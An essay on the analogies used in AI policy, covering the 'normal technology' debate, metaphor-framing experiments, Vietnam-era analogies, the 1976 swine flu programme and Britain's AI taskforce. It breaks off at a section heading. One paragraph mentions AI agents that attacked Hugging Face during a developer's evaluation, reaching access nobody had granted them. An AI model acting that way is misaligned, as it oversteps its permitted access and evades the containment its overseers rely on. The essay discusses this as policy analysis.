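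Narayanan and Kapoor's list of resilience measures includes early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Wasil and colleagues, who start from emergencies, recommend much the same. They disagree mainly over licences for powerful models, limits on publishing their weights, and emergency powers over what companies release. Even here, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to support open models "cautiously" and to improve their readiness to change course if AI develops differently. A government that took this advice would have to decide what evidence should make it change course, who would watch for it and what they would do next, and those decisions would make up most of an emergency plan.

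### How the argument has fared in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. He agreed that it was normal in its economic effects, since growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent, but disagreed that it was normal in terms of safety. AI models develop abilities that their developers don't foresee, and he thought this justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

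In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that restrictions can gain a few months at most, because published models are only months behind the best private ones, and that a government that wanted more time would need ever wider powers over research and publishing.

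Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is software that searches for security flaws. These programs have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. Fifteen-year-olds once brought down leading e-commerce sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

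The essay also acknowledges that resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US federal government does badly, while a president can impose restrictions alone. Britain had the same problem after Exercise Cygnus, when officials knew what to fix but mostly didn't. So the fair comparison is between imperfect restrictions and the resilience that governments will actually pay for. A few months' delay could be worthwhile if it gave hospitals time to repair their software, and the essay accepts that well-run testing before release might help in this way.

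Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified their position on capabilities somewhat. In their 2025 guide, they claimed that their thesis would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if that happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published by July 2026, Narayanan (2026) made the exception part of the thesis, defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

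According to an August 2026 essay in their list, *At a glance*, AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In the underlying study, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected the results. This is useful evidence about the exception, but it comes from only two cases, and the field changes within months.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the guide's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The original essay adds that a system must be shown to work on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. But nobody had trusted OpenAI's agents with access to Hugging Face, and they did their damage during a developer's evaluation. A defender could answer that an agent able to reach the internet is effectively deployed already, and that containment and monitoring are familiar security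 problems. I find that answer reasonable, but it extends "deployment" to what happens inside AI companies, so governments would have to watch laboratories as well as users.

### Print, markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans compare large models to writing, print, internet search, markets and bureaucracies. They think it is a mistake to treat the models mainly as intelligent agents, whether present or about to arrive. Writing, print and search let people use what others know. Markets and bureaucracies also condense information that no individual could handle. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers want, and a government file reduces a person to a few categories. Large models condense an enormous collection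 of human writing and images and let people draw on it.

On this view, AI has no arrival date to prepare for. The useful questions are who benefits, what gets lost when a model condenses the record, and whether the people who produced the record get paid. Governments would still need to prepare, but through permanent institutions rather than a crisis team. They would need copyright rules, labour policy, support for journalism, and research into whether models make culture more uniform.

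Comparing AI to a market doesn't rule out crises, however. Markets can collapse even though they have no minds, which is why governments insure bank deposits and central banks lend in a panic. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of market can therefore want shutdown tools without believing that AI minds are alien.

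The library comparison fits chatbots better than the systems of 2026, which, unlike libraries, can break into other systems. Farrell and his co-authors could reply that a bureaucracy can do harm that none of its officials intended, and that 700 cooperating agents resemble one. But in that case somebody must be able to stop the agents quickly, which emergency planners also demand.

### Barnett's case against most analogies

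Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, wants people to use far fewer of these comparisons. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, he accepts that an analogy can explain an idea or give readers a mental picture. But he objects that audiences mistake the picture for an argument, and that speakers often intend them to. The picture makes the speaker seem to have a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, when often no such model exists.

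Barnett also sees a double standard. People worried about AI readily reject the comparison to Google Maps. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that a person designed Google Maps and wrote code to match the design, whereas nobody produces a modern AI system that way. Barnett agrees that the analogy is bad, but asks whether it is much better to say that superhuman AI would dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees. Chimpanzees didn't build humans, choose what we learned or test us before release.

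A comparison adds no evidence if the speaker can choose it after reaching the conclusion. Hinton uses an approaching alien fleet to argue that people should be very worried about AI. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, whom Mounk interviewed in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, puts human extinction through AI in the same category as the possibility that "aliens might land tomorrow", which nobody worries about. The two men disagree about how likely the danger is, and each uses a version of the alien comparison that fits his own estimate.

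Barnett recommends studying AI systems directly. This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the need for comparison. No one can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so a researcher who measures today's models to learn about those of 2030 assumes the two are alike in the relevant ways. Today's models are a much closer comparison than chimpanzees, but that assumption can still be wrong.

Barnett's critics can also say that analogies are useful when people treat them as weak evidence, ranked below measurements and statistics on similar past cases. An analogy can suggest a question that nobody had asked. His criticism is strongest against forecasts, where people often use an analogy in place of evidence, and weaker against a template that has passed the three checks.

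### "Normal" is a comparison too

Sceptics' analogies need the same rigour as the ones they criticise. *Analogy bank for AI safety* illustrates the usual form of argument with cigarettes: they may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. Much of the economic case for seeing AI as a normal technology takes the same form, arguing that AI is like electricity, which spread slowly, so AI will spread slowly too.

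Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly assume that AI is "sufficiently similar" to past technologies for established patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. That is a fair starting point for predicting diffusion, which economists have studied in many technologies, but it is a less secure guide to risk. They reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, arguing that there is no useful class of past cases to base them on. A lack of similar cases also makes reassurance hard to justify.

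The essay classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intent with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers thought had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out a collision. But astronomers could make those measurements only because observatories were already tracking asteroids, so the example supports continuous monitoring at least as much as it supports staying calm.

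The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the theses in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including slow diffusion and the low priority given to speculative risks. Critics like these need to say which difference between AI and electricity matters, because if AI is too unlike earlier technologies for us to learn anything from electricity, we can't learn anything from pandemics or the atomic bomb either. One relevant difference is that a capable AI system might do much of the work of fitting itself into a company, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that laws, regulators and other outside limits would still slow adoption. Evidence from firms that have adopted AI agents could help settle this.

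The word "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* also persuades people independently of the evidence. A reviewer in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, calls it a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and expects people to misread it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that the word hardly suits a future in which machines can replace people in much of what they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted to signal an alternative to treating AI as exceptional.

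### Who gains from calling it an emergency?

Some critics suspect that emergency comparisons serve the companies that make AI. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has proposed an agency like the IAEA. A licence to train powerful models would be a small expense for OpenAI but perhaps an impossible one for a university. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation would reduce competition and leave safety research to the few people with access to the best models.

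The effect on competition is plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone invented the danger. People who oppose regulation or dismiss the danger can also have something to gain. Some opponents of California's AI safety bill were, in the essay's words, "self-interested companies", and Jensen Huang, who dismisses Hinton's warnings, sells the chips that AI runs on. A better approach is to ask who would gain from each measure. A licence may protect large firms from rivals, while a duty to report incidents, or legal protection for employees who warn the government, mostly burdens the large firms.

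Afina and Lewis made the other charge, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Scott Alexander's blog post *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* repeats his parody of this argument, in which someone says that because climate change is causing wildfires now, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that future climate change is an acceleration of present climate change, whereas today's AI might never lead to superintelligence. His objection is fair, but it concerns whether the later danger is real and doesn't show that attention to one harm reduces attention to the other.

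In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that reading about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public worry, but the experiments didn't test how a ministry divides a fixed budget or how legislators divide their time, where one subject can crowd out another.

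### Can a planner use several analogies at once?

Each comparison misses problems that another makes obvious, so a planner might use several. Electricity draws attention to slow adoption, while the Industrial Revolution raises the issues of lost jobs and who keeps the profits. Climate change shows how one country can leave costs to others, and nuclear fission draws attention to the risk of catastrophe. Comparisons with the brain or its neocortex suggest how abilities might grow with scale, and comparisons with aliens suggest that fluent speech can hide unfamiliar reasoning.

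In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its worst risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to earlier computing in the way use spreads while production stays concentrated. He recommends ordinary standards, audits and liability for most uses, and separate measures for extreme ones, including capability thresholds, staged release and kill-switches.

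He finds history reassuring because, in his view, it contains rapid shifts but no complete break, as institutions eventually absorbed every shock. His examples include the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases that followed 1492. European states and markets absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive. Examples chosen from the standpoint of the societies that lasted will always make adaptation look reliable.

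Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining parts of opposed worldviews works at all. In their guide, they warn that the result may be an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the worldviews rest on very different accounts of how technology affects society. They also argue in the original essay that a defence against uncontrollable superintelligence may worsen the risks of normal technology, and vice versa. The table shows where that conflict arises and where it doesn't.

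| Measure | Pandemics and nuclear weapons | Normal technology | Cultural technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and early warning | For | For | For, as with market surveillance |
| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | For | Strongly for | Little to say |
| Limits on publishing model weights | Often for | Against, for now | Probably against, if they restrict access to knowledge |
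| Emergency power to halt training | For | Against, except as a last resort | Little to say, though circuit breakers are a precedent |
| Help for displaced workers and for journalism | Little to say | For | For |

A government can act on the first row at once, without settling which comparison is right. The second and last rows are nearly as easy, since no comparison opposes them and the obstacle is money. The third and fourth rows are harder because they require a choice even after a minister has considered all the analogies, since a company either publishes a model's weights or keeps them.

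Makrehchi suggests choosing by five tests of whether AI has left the familiar pattern: whether simple trends still predict performance, whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets, schools and law can adapt within years. These tests would be more useful with numerical thresholds. "Materially improve" could mean a 5 per cent faster training run or a tenfold one, and officials who have to decide which during a crisis will probably wait for more proof, as health authorities did in January 2020.

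A government could turn these analogies into a policy by setting thresholds in advance. For example, it could allow open publication of models now and commit to reviewing that rule within a month if independent tests found that AI systems had doubled the speed of AI research without human direction. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, and someone who sees AI as a normal technology might set it higher than someone who expects it to resemble a pandemic. But they could argue about one number and one set of measurements, which is easier than arguing about whether AI is more like electricity or nuclear weapons.

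## Do analogies change what people and governments decide?

Maas's five stages of policymaking and Neustadt and May's worksheets are both based on the assumption that a comparison can change a decision. Psychologists have tested this on members of the public, mostly with metaphors for crime. Historians have looked for evidence of it in government records of decisions that had real stakes, but nobody can rerun those decisions with a different analogy.

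### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and half that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were identical. Asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reforms, such as better schools. Most students said the crime figures had influenced their answer, and only 15 cited the metaphor.

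In later experiments in the series, with American adults recruited online, a single word in the opening sentence, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce a similar gap. The gap disappeared when participants only gave a synonym for one of the words before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word seems to influence people only when it describes crime. The metaphor also affected what people wanted to find out: 40 per cent of those who read that crime was a beast chose to look into the police or prisons, against 22 per cent of those who read that it was a virus. This effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. If AI metaphors work the same way, mentioning the atomic bomb at the start of a speech will influence how listeners take in the rest, but mentioning it at the end may have no effect.

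Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the test and added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's preferences before as well as after reading. They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could extend either metaphor through the text. None of the experiments, the largest with 1,026 participants, showed an effect of the metaphor. In the two that measured preferences twice, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

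In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion about one of the answers had changed. Participants in these later studies chose from five measures, including neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated these programmes at 59 in 2011 but at 37 by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found the expected effect both in the largest of Steen's experiments and in a new one. They then ran another experiment that left out neighbourhood watch and offered only two options, street patrols and education.

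| Test | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, students, metaphor repeated | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, online, one word | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, online, synonym task only | 64% | 65% |
| 2014, Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, first choice | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, original-text data from that experiment and a new one, with neighbourhood watch counted as reform | 34% | 30% |
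| 2015, patrols or education only | 61% | 53% |

The result in the last row is the best evidence that the effect is real, though it was only just statistically significant. The recoding is less convincing, because researchers who choose a coding after seeing the data can often find one that supports their hypothesis, even if these two had a good reason for theirs. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also found an effect. But the effect now looks much smaller than it first did. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor affected opinion more than party allegiance did. In their two-option experiment of 2015, the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, compared with 22 between Republicans and Democrats.

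Studies of other political metaphors also point to a small effect. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments, with almost 35,000 participants, that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who read the metaphor would agree with its message more than about 54 per cent of those who didn't, when 50 per cent would mean no effect. Metaphors affected beliefs more than attitudes, and had no clear effect on what people intended to do. None of the experiments measured political behaviour. Unpublished and less prominent studies found smaller effects than journal articles did, so 0.11 may be slightly too high.

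The average combines metaphorical words alone, which had an effect of only 0.04, with messages built on a metaphorical idea, which had an effect of 0.22. An example of the second kind is news coverage of an election as a contest of strategy, which treats the election as a kind of war even if it contains no military words. Calling AI "the new atomic bomb" once therefore probably does little to change opinion, while describing every AI policy in terms of which country is ahead may do more, even without any mention of an arms race.

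These results may understate the effect of a frightening comparison. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 works, found that scholars who analyse real political language tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do. But experiments may also exaggerate the effect, because participants usually read one message and answer at once, without hearing a competing comparison.

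### A general, a tumour and a hint

People in the crime experiments were given a metaphor, but officials facing something new often have to think of a useful precedent themselves, which is much harder. In 1980 the psychologists Gick and Holyoak published experiments using a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

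Some participants first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, about 10 per cent of people solved the tumour puzzle unaided, and about 30 per cent solved it after reading the story. With a hint to use the story, 75 to 92 per cent solved it. Most people could apply the analogy but hadn't noticed that it was relevant, although they had read the story minutes earlier. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that without a hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who hadn't.

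Surface similarity matters here too, as it did in Gentner's film experiment. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people are much less likely to connect problems that look different and come from different fields, so a minister may know a lot about bank runs or aviation accidents and never connect them with AI. Someone whose job is to suggest less obvious precedents could help, much as the hint did.

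That person would also strongly influence the answer. In one of the 1980 experiments, some participants read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the fortress. Of these, 80 per cent suggested operating to open a path to the tumour, compared with 43 per cent of everyone else. Some people who had read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue, for example with a shield, but nobody who had read about the divided army did. With only ten people in each group, this second difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a good analogy can keep people from looking for other solutions.

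People seem to apply analogies more readily when they have more than one case to compare. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak found that asking people to summarise a single story, or telling them its principle, did little to help them apply it to the tumour problem. People who compared two stories with the same underlying solution often worked out the principle themselves, and those who described it best were the most likely to apply it. A planner could similarly ask what a pandemic and a bank run have in common, and then whether AI shares it.

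### How the American public describes AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 people online, about a thousand in each of twelve months, and matched the sample to the national population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. They removed answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot, which left 11,790. They then used software to group answers with similar meanings and merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

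When Americans were asked how AI works, the most common comparisons were a tool and a brain, at about 10 per cent each, followed by a search engine, an assistant and a robot. A genie accounted for 4 per cent, a god for 1 per cent and a thief for 0.5 per cent. Nuclear weapons, pandemics and alien invasions are not among the 20 comparisons. Most Americans evidently don't use the comparisons that planners argue over, though this may be partly because the question asked how AI works and not how dangerous it is.

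Over the period, metaphors that treated AI as human-like became 34 per cent more common. People called AI a teacher or a friend more often and a computer less often. The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Those who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. But knowing which metaphor people chose only slightly helped the researchers predict trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and use of AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, the 20 metaphors another 3 per cent, and the warmth, competence and human-likeness that the researchers measured in people's wording another 6 per cent.

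As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, the survey can't show that metaphors cause trust. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may distrust AI and call it a thief because of that loss. The survey also didn't ask about regulation, so it doesn't show whether people who think of AI as a genie are more likely to want an inspectorate.

### The missing experiment on AI policy

To test whether the planners' analogies affect support for policies, researchers would have to give people the same facts about AI with different analogies. No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have done this with nuclear weapons, pandemics, arms races and aliens, although some have come close. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied whether briefing packets described AI in human-like terms, and gave another group articles about severe risks to society.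 This tests the effect of alarming material, but not whether a nuclear analogy has a different effect from a pandemic one. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants compared proposals that contained no analogies. The proposals varied in who would regulate AI (governments or technology firms), whether the rules would be national or international, and whether the aim was safety or innovation.

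The second design would be easy to extend. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation points out that "an FDA for AI" suggests a government agency that inspects products before approving them, while "an MPAA for AI", named after the film industry's trade association, suggests that companies regulate themselves. Researchers could describe the same government regulator to all participants and tell only some of them that it resembles the FDA. Any difference in support for the regulator would come from the comparison. Steen's work suggests including a version with no analogy and asking for people's views beforehand.

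If AI analogies have the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found, such an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Comparing four analogies with a neutral version would take about 6,500 people in total. A smaller experiment could easily miss an effect of this size. Until someone runs a large enough experiment, claims that nuclear language makes the public favour treaties, or that pandemic language makes it favour emergency powers, are guesses based on research about other subjects.

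### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Even a large effect on the public wouldn't show that analogies influence governments. Officials have more time and information than the public, and colleagues who disagree with them. They also have reasons to look for a precedent after making up their minds. An analogy guides a decision if the official would have chosen differently without it, and only justifies the decision if the official used it to defend a choice they would have made anyway.

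The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tried to tell the two apart in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how the United States went to war in Vietnam. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson first ordered sustained bombing of North Vietnam and then, in July, announced an increase in American troops there from 75,000 to 125,000. His advisers argued from three main precedents:

| Precedent | What officials took from it | What it implied for Vietnam |
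|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Giving in to Hitler's demands had encouraged him to make more | Resist, though not how |
| Korea, 1950–53 | American troops had saved South Korea, but China entered the war when they approached its border | Send troops, but don't provoke China |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Vietnamese forces had defeated France, a stronger power | Expect to lose, and get out |

The Rockefeller Foundation essay describes the debate as one between Munich and Korea, with Korea as the quagmire to avoid. In Khong's account, however, most of Johnson's advisers thought Korea showed that the United States could save a non-communist country by fighting for it. The main opponent of escalation, Under Secretary of State George Ball, relied on the French defeat instead.

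To test whether analogies influenced Johnson's decision, Khong read the records of private meetings and memos as well as speeches, because an official who uses an analogy only in public may be using it to persuade. He found that officials used the same comparisons in private. He then asked whether each analogy fitted the option Johnson chose better than the options he rejected. Munich could support almost any form of resistance, including all-out war, while Korea fitted Johnson's choice to increase the bombing gradually, send ground troops and avoid invading the North. Finally, Khong considered other explanations, such as the policy of containing communism and Johnson's worries about domestic politics. He argued that these explain why Johnson wanted to act but explain less well why he chose this way of acting.

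Private records are weaker evidence than they seem, because officials also use them to persuade each other. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, argued in a memo to Johnson that the French defeat was a poor guide, since France had fought an unpopular colonial war and was divided at home. Bundy was plainly making a case, but he would hardly have bothered if he thought the comparison couldn't sway the president. The match between Korea and the chosen option is better evidence, although a cautious president might have chosen a limited war without any precedent. Johnson's later statement to his biographer Doris Kearns, that leaving Vietnam would have repeated the mistake made at Munich, is the weakest evidence, because by then he had a failed war to defend.

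Khong concludes that analogies guided the decisions and that officials used them badly. Korea and Vietnam looked alike because each was an Asian country divided between a communist north and a non-communist south. Ball had pointed out in 1964 that South Korea had a stable government and an army willing to fight, that the United Nations had backed the war, and that the enemy had invaded openly across a border. In South Vietnam, the government kept changing and much of the fighting was an insurgency. These differences should have counted for more than the similar north-south division, because they concerned why intervention had worked in Korea. Ball's colleagues heard his objection but mostly kept using the analogy.

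Applying Khong's test to AI would require records that governments usually keep closed for decades. A minister who calls for an "IAEA for AI" in a speech may have reached that view by studying nuclear inspections, or may have already wanted an international agency and chosen the most respectable example. The analogy probably guided the proposal if early drafts copied a feature unique to the IAEA, but probably didn't if the label appeared only in the final press release.

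### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early February 1976 an army recruit, Private David Lewis, died of influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey after leaving his sickbed to join a march. Laboratories found that he and several other soldiers had a strain of swine flu. Further tests suggested that it had infected about 230 people at the base, though only 13, including Lewis, became seriously ill. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans by the estimates of the time, and most people under 50 had no antibodies to the new strain.

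David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control, sent his superiors a memo in March that mentioned the link with 1918 and its death toll. He recommended vaccinating the whole country. His advice also drew on the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, when most of the vaccine had arrived too late to help, and health officials didn't want to miss another chance. As the warning moved up through the government, it became more definite. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the 1918 virus was expected to return and projected to kill one million Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced, with the vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him, that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

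Vaccinations began on 1 October, after a long dispute about who would pay if the vaccine harmed people. In about ten weeks, more than 40 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, received the vaccine. Doctors then began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and is sometimes fatal. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Investigators counted 532 people who developed the syndrome soon after vaccination. Some would have developed it anyway, but the investigators estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. No pandemic followed, and the outbreak at Fort Dix didn't spread beyond the base.

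Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg investigated the affair for the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, and published *The Swine Flu Affair* in 1978. They criticised specialists for being overconfident in theories based on little evidence and for pushing politicians towards the answer they wanted. Some public health officials had long hoped to show what preventive medicine could do. The comparison with 1918 may therefore have guided Ford, who knew little about influenza, and mainly served some of his advisers as a justification for a programme they already favoured. Asking whether "the government" believed the analogy would miss this difference.

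In March 1976, there were good reasons to doubt the comparison with the 1918 flu. The new virus had killed one soldier and had not turned up in other communities. Doctors also had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many flu patients in 1918. The new virus's relation to the 1918 virus was evidence that many people lacked immunity, but poor evidence that it would be as deadly.

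The decision to vaccinate everyone is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. A pandemic with the 1918 death rate, which Sencer's memo put at more than 400 per 100,000 people, would have killed about 870,000 people in a population of about 218 million. Even if the chance of such a pandemic was only 1 per cent, the expected toll was 8,700 deaths. Vaccinating everyone would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, most of them not fatal. If the vaccine worked well, vaccination would have been reasonable even if officials had known about the syndrome in advance. Sencer argued decades later that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little.

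But Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March, because it took months to make, and waited until the autumn to decide whether to inject it. Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful criticism is that officials made both decisions in March. At a meeting of the government's vaccine advisers that month, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked what evidence would make them stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody gave him a proper answer. By the summer, with no sign of the virus elsewhere, even Sabin favoured stockpiling. Neustadt and May based the question about new evidence in their method on Alexander's, and called it "Alexander's question".

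Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could cross the country faster than health workers could give out a stored vaccine. Whether it was safe to wait depended on how fast the virus spread and how fast clinics could vaccinate people, and the comparison with 1918 couldn't settle either question. A government preparing for advanced AI will face a similar choice between building a capability and using it. It could pay for shutdown tools and train people to use them now, then wait for evidence about a particular system before deciding whether to halt it. Before choosing to wait, it would have to find out how long a shutdown takes in practice and how much harm the system could do in the meantime.

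## What happened to AI expert teams built on these models?

Khong had to work out from archives whether an analogy had shaped a decision. The influence is easier to judge for Britain's 2023 AI taskforce, because the government named its template when it announced the first funding. Its April 2023 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, presented the new unit as a copy of the successful COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The government was comparing the two units' jobs, not AI and a virus, and it assumed that a unit good at getting vaccines quickly was a good pattern for one dealing with AI.

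### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

The Vaccine Taskforce started in spring 2020, when nobody knew whether any COVID-19 vaccine would work. Its chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who invested in new drugs, and she reported directly to the prime minister. Her team made deals without waiting for trial results, and by the end of the year it had deals for seven vaccines of four types, so the plan could succeed even if most of them failed. If each vaccine had a 30 per cent chance of success, and the chances were independent, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would work (1 − 0.7^7). Choosing several types brought the chances closer to independent, since a flaw in one type could make every vaccine of that type fail.

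In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence, a public affairs manager at Oxford University and a former Treasury adviser, give three reasons for the unit's success. It had measurable targets for vaccines bought and doses delivered by a set date. It had a ring-fenced budget, quick ministerial approval and influence over several departments. It was also allowed to spend money on bets that might fail.

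Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020, before any other Western country. The taskforce was only partly responsible, since the British regulator approved the vaccine almost three weeks before the European Union's did, and the health service gave the injections. But the doses were available because the taskforce had ordered them months earlier. This template therefore passes the first check, whether the preparation helped, better than most others borrowed for AI.

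Its success also depended on what the team could offer drug companies, which wanted large advance orders that Britain had the money to place. In December 2020 the National Audit Office estimated that buying, making and deploying vaccines could cost up to £11.7 billion. The AI taskforce began with £100 million, less than a hundredth of that, and the companies it would deal with did not need its money.

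### From building capability to judging risk

In April 2023 the government funded a taskforce to build "sovereign" national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The £100 million was for infrastructure and for public services to buy AI, and ministers expected the first pilots within six months. About £900 million more was going into computing. A team with that job would place orders and back several suppliers, much as Bingham's had.

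By June the taskforce's job was changing. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said the chair would have "the same agility and delegated authority" as the vaccine team, but made safety research a key focus for the months before Britain's AI summit in November. In September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk in the most advanced AI, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". The full progress reports of September 2023, February 2024 and May 2024 do not mention the public-service pilots.

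Within five months, the government had changed the task but kept the template. The table compares the original with the team in September 2023.

| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce | AI taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Outside leader | Bingham, a venture capitalist, reporting to the prime minister | Hogarth, a technology investor, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary |
| Money | Ring-fenced, in the billions | £100 million at first, under ordinary Treasury controls |
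| Authority | Fast approval and influence across departments | Promised in June, but the unit was part of one department |
| Measure of success | Vaccines bought and doses delivered | Mainly the research experience of its staff |
| Several bets at once | Seven vaccines | Several research partners and kinds of test, but no product that might fail |
| What companies got from it | Large orders | Free expert testing, and some influence on future standards |

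The government copied the leadership most closely and, as the closing note of the September report showed, the freedom from ordinary rules least. Although the unit was "a start-up that will move fast", the department's top civil servant was accountable for its spending, and the Treasury treated that spending like any other.

A contrasting case came three years later, in June 2026, when the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced Taskforce RAID, a defence unit that would get AI tools to the armed forces. RAID has explicit exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. It also delivers equipment, which is closer to the vaccine team's work than evaluation is.

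Hogarth added his own nuclear comparison in the September report, where he thanked the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, for his "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. The comparison was a compliment to a colleague and did not shape the unit's design.

### Hiring, which went well

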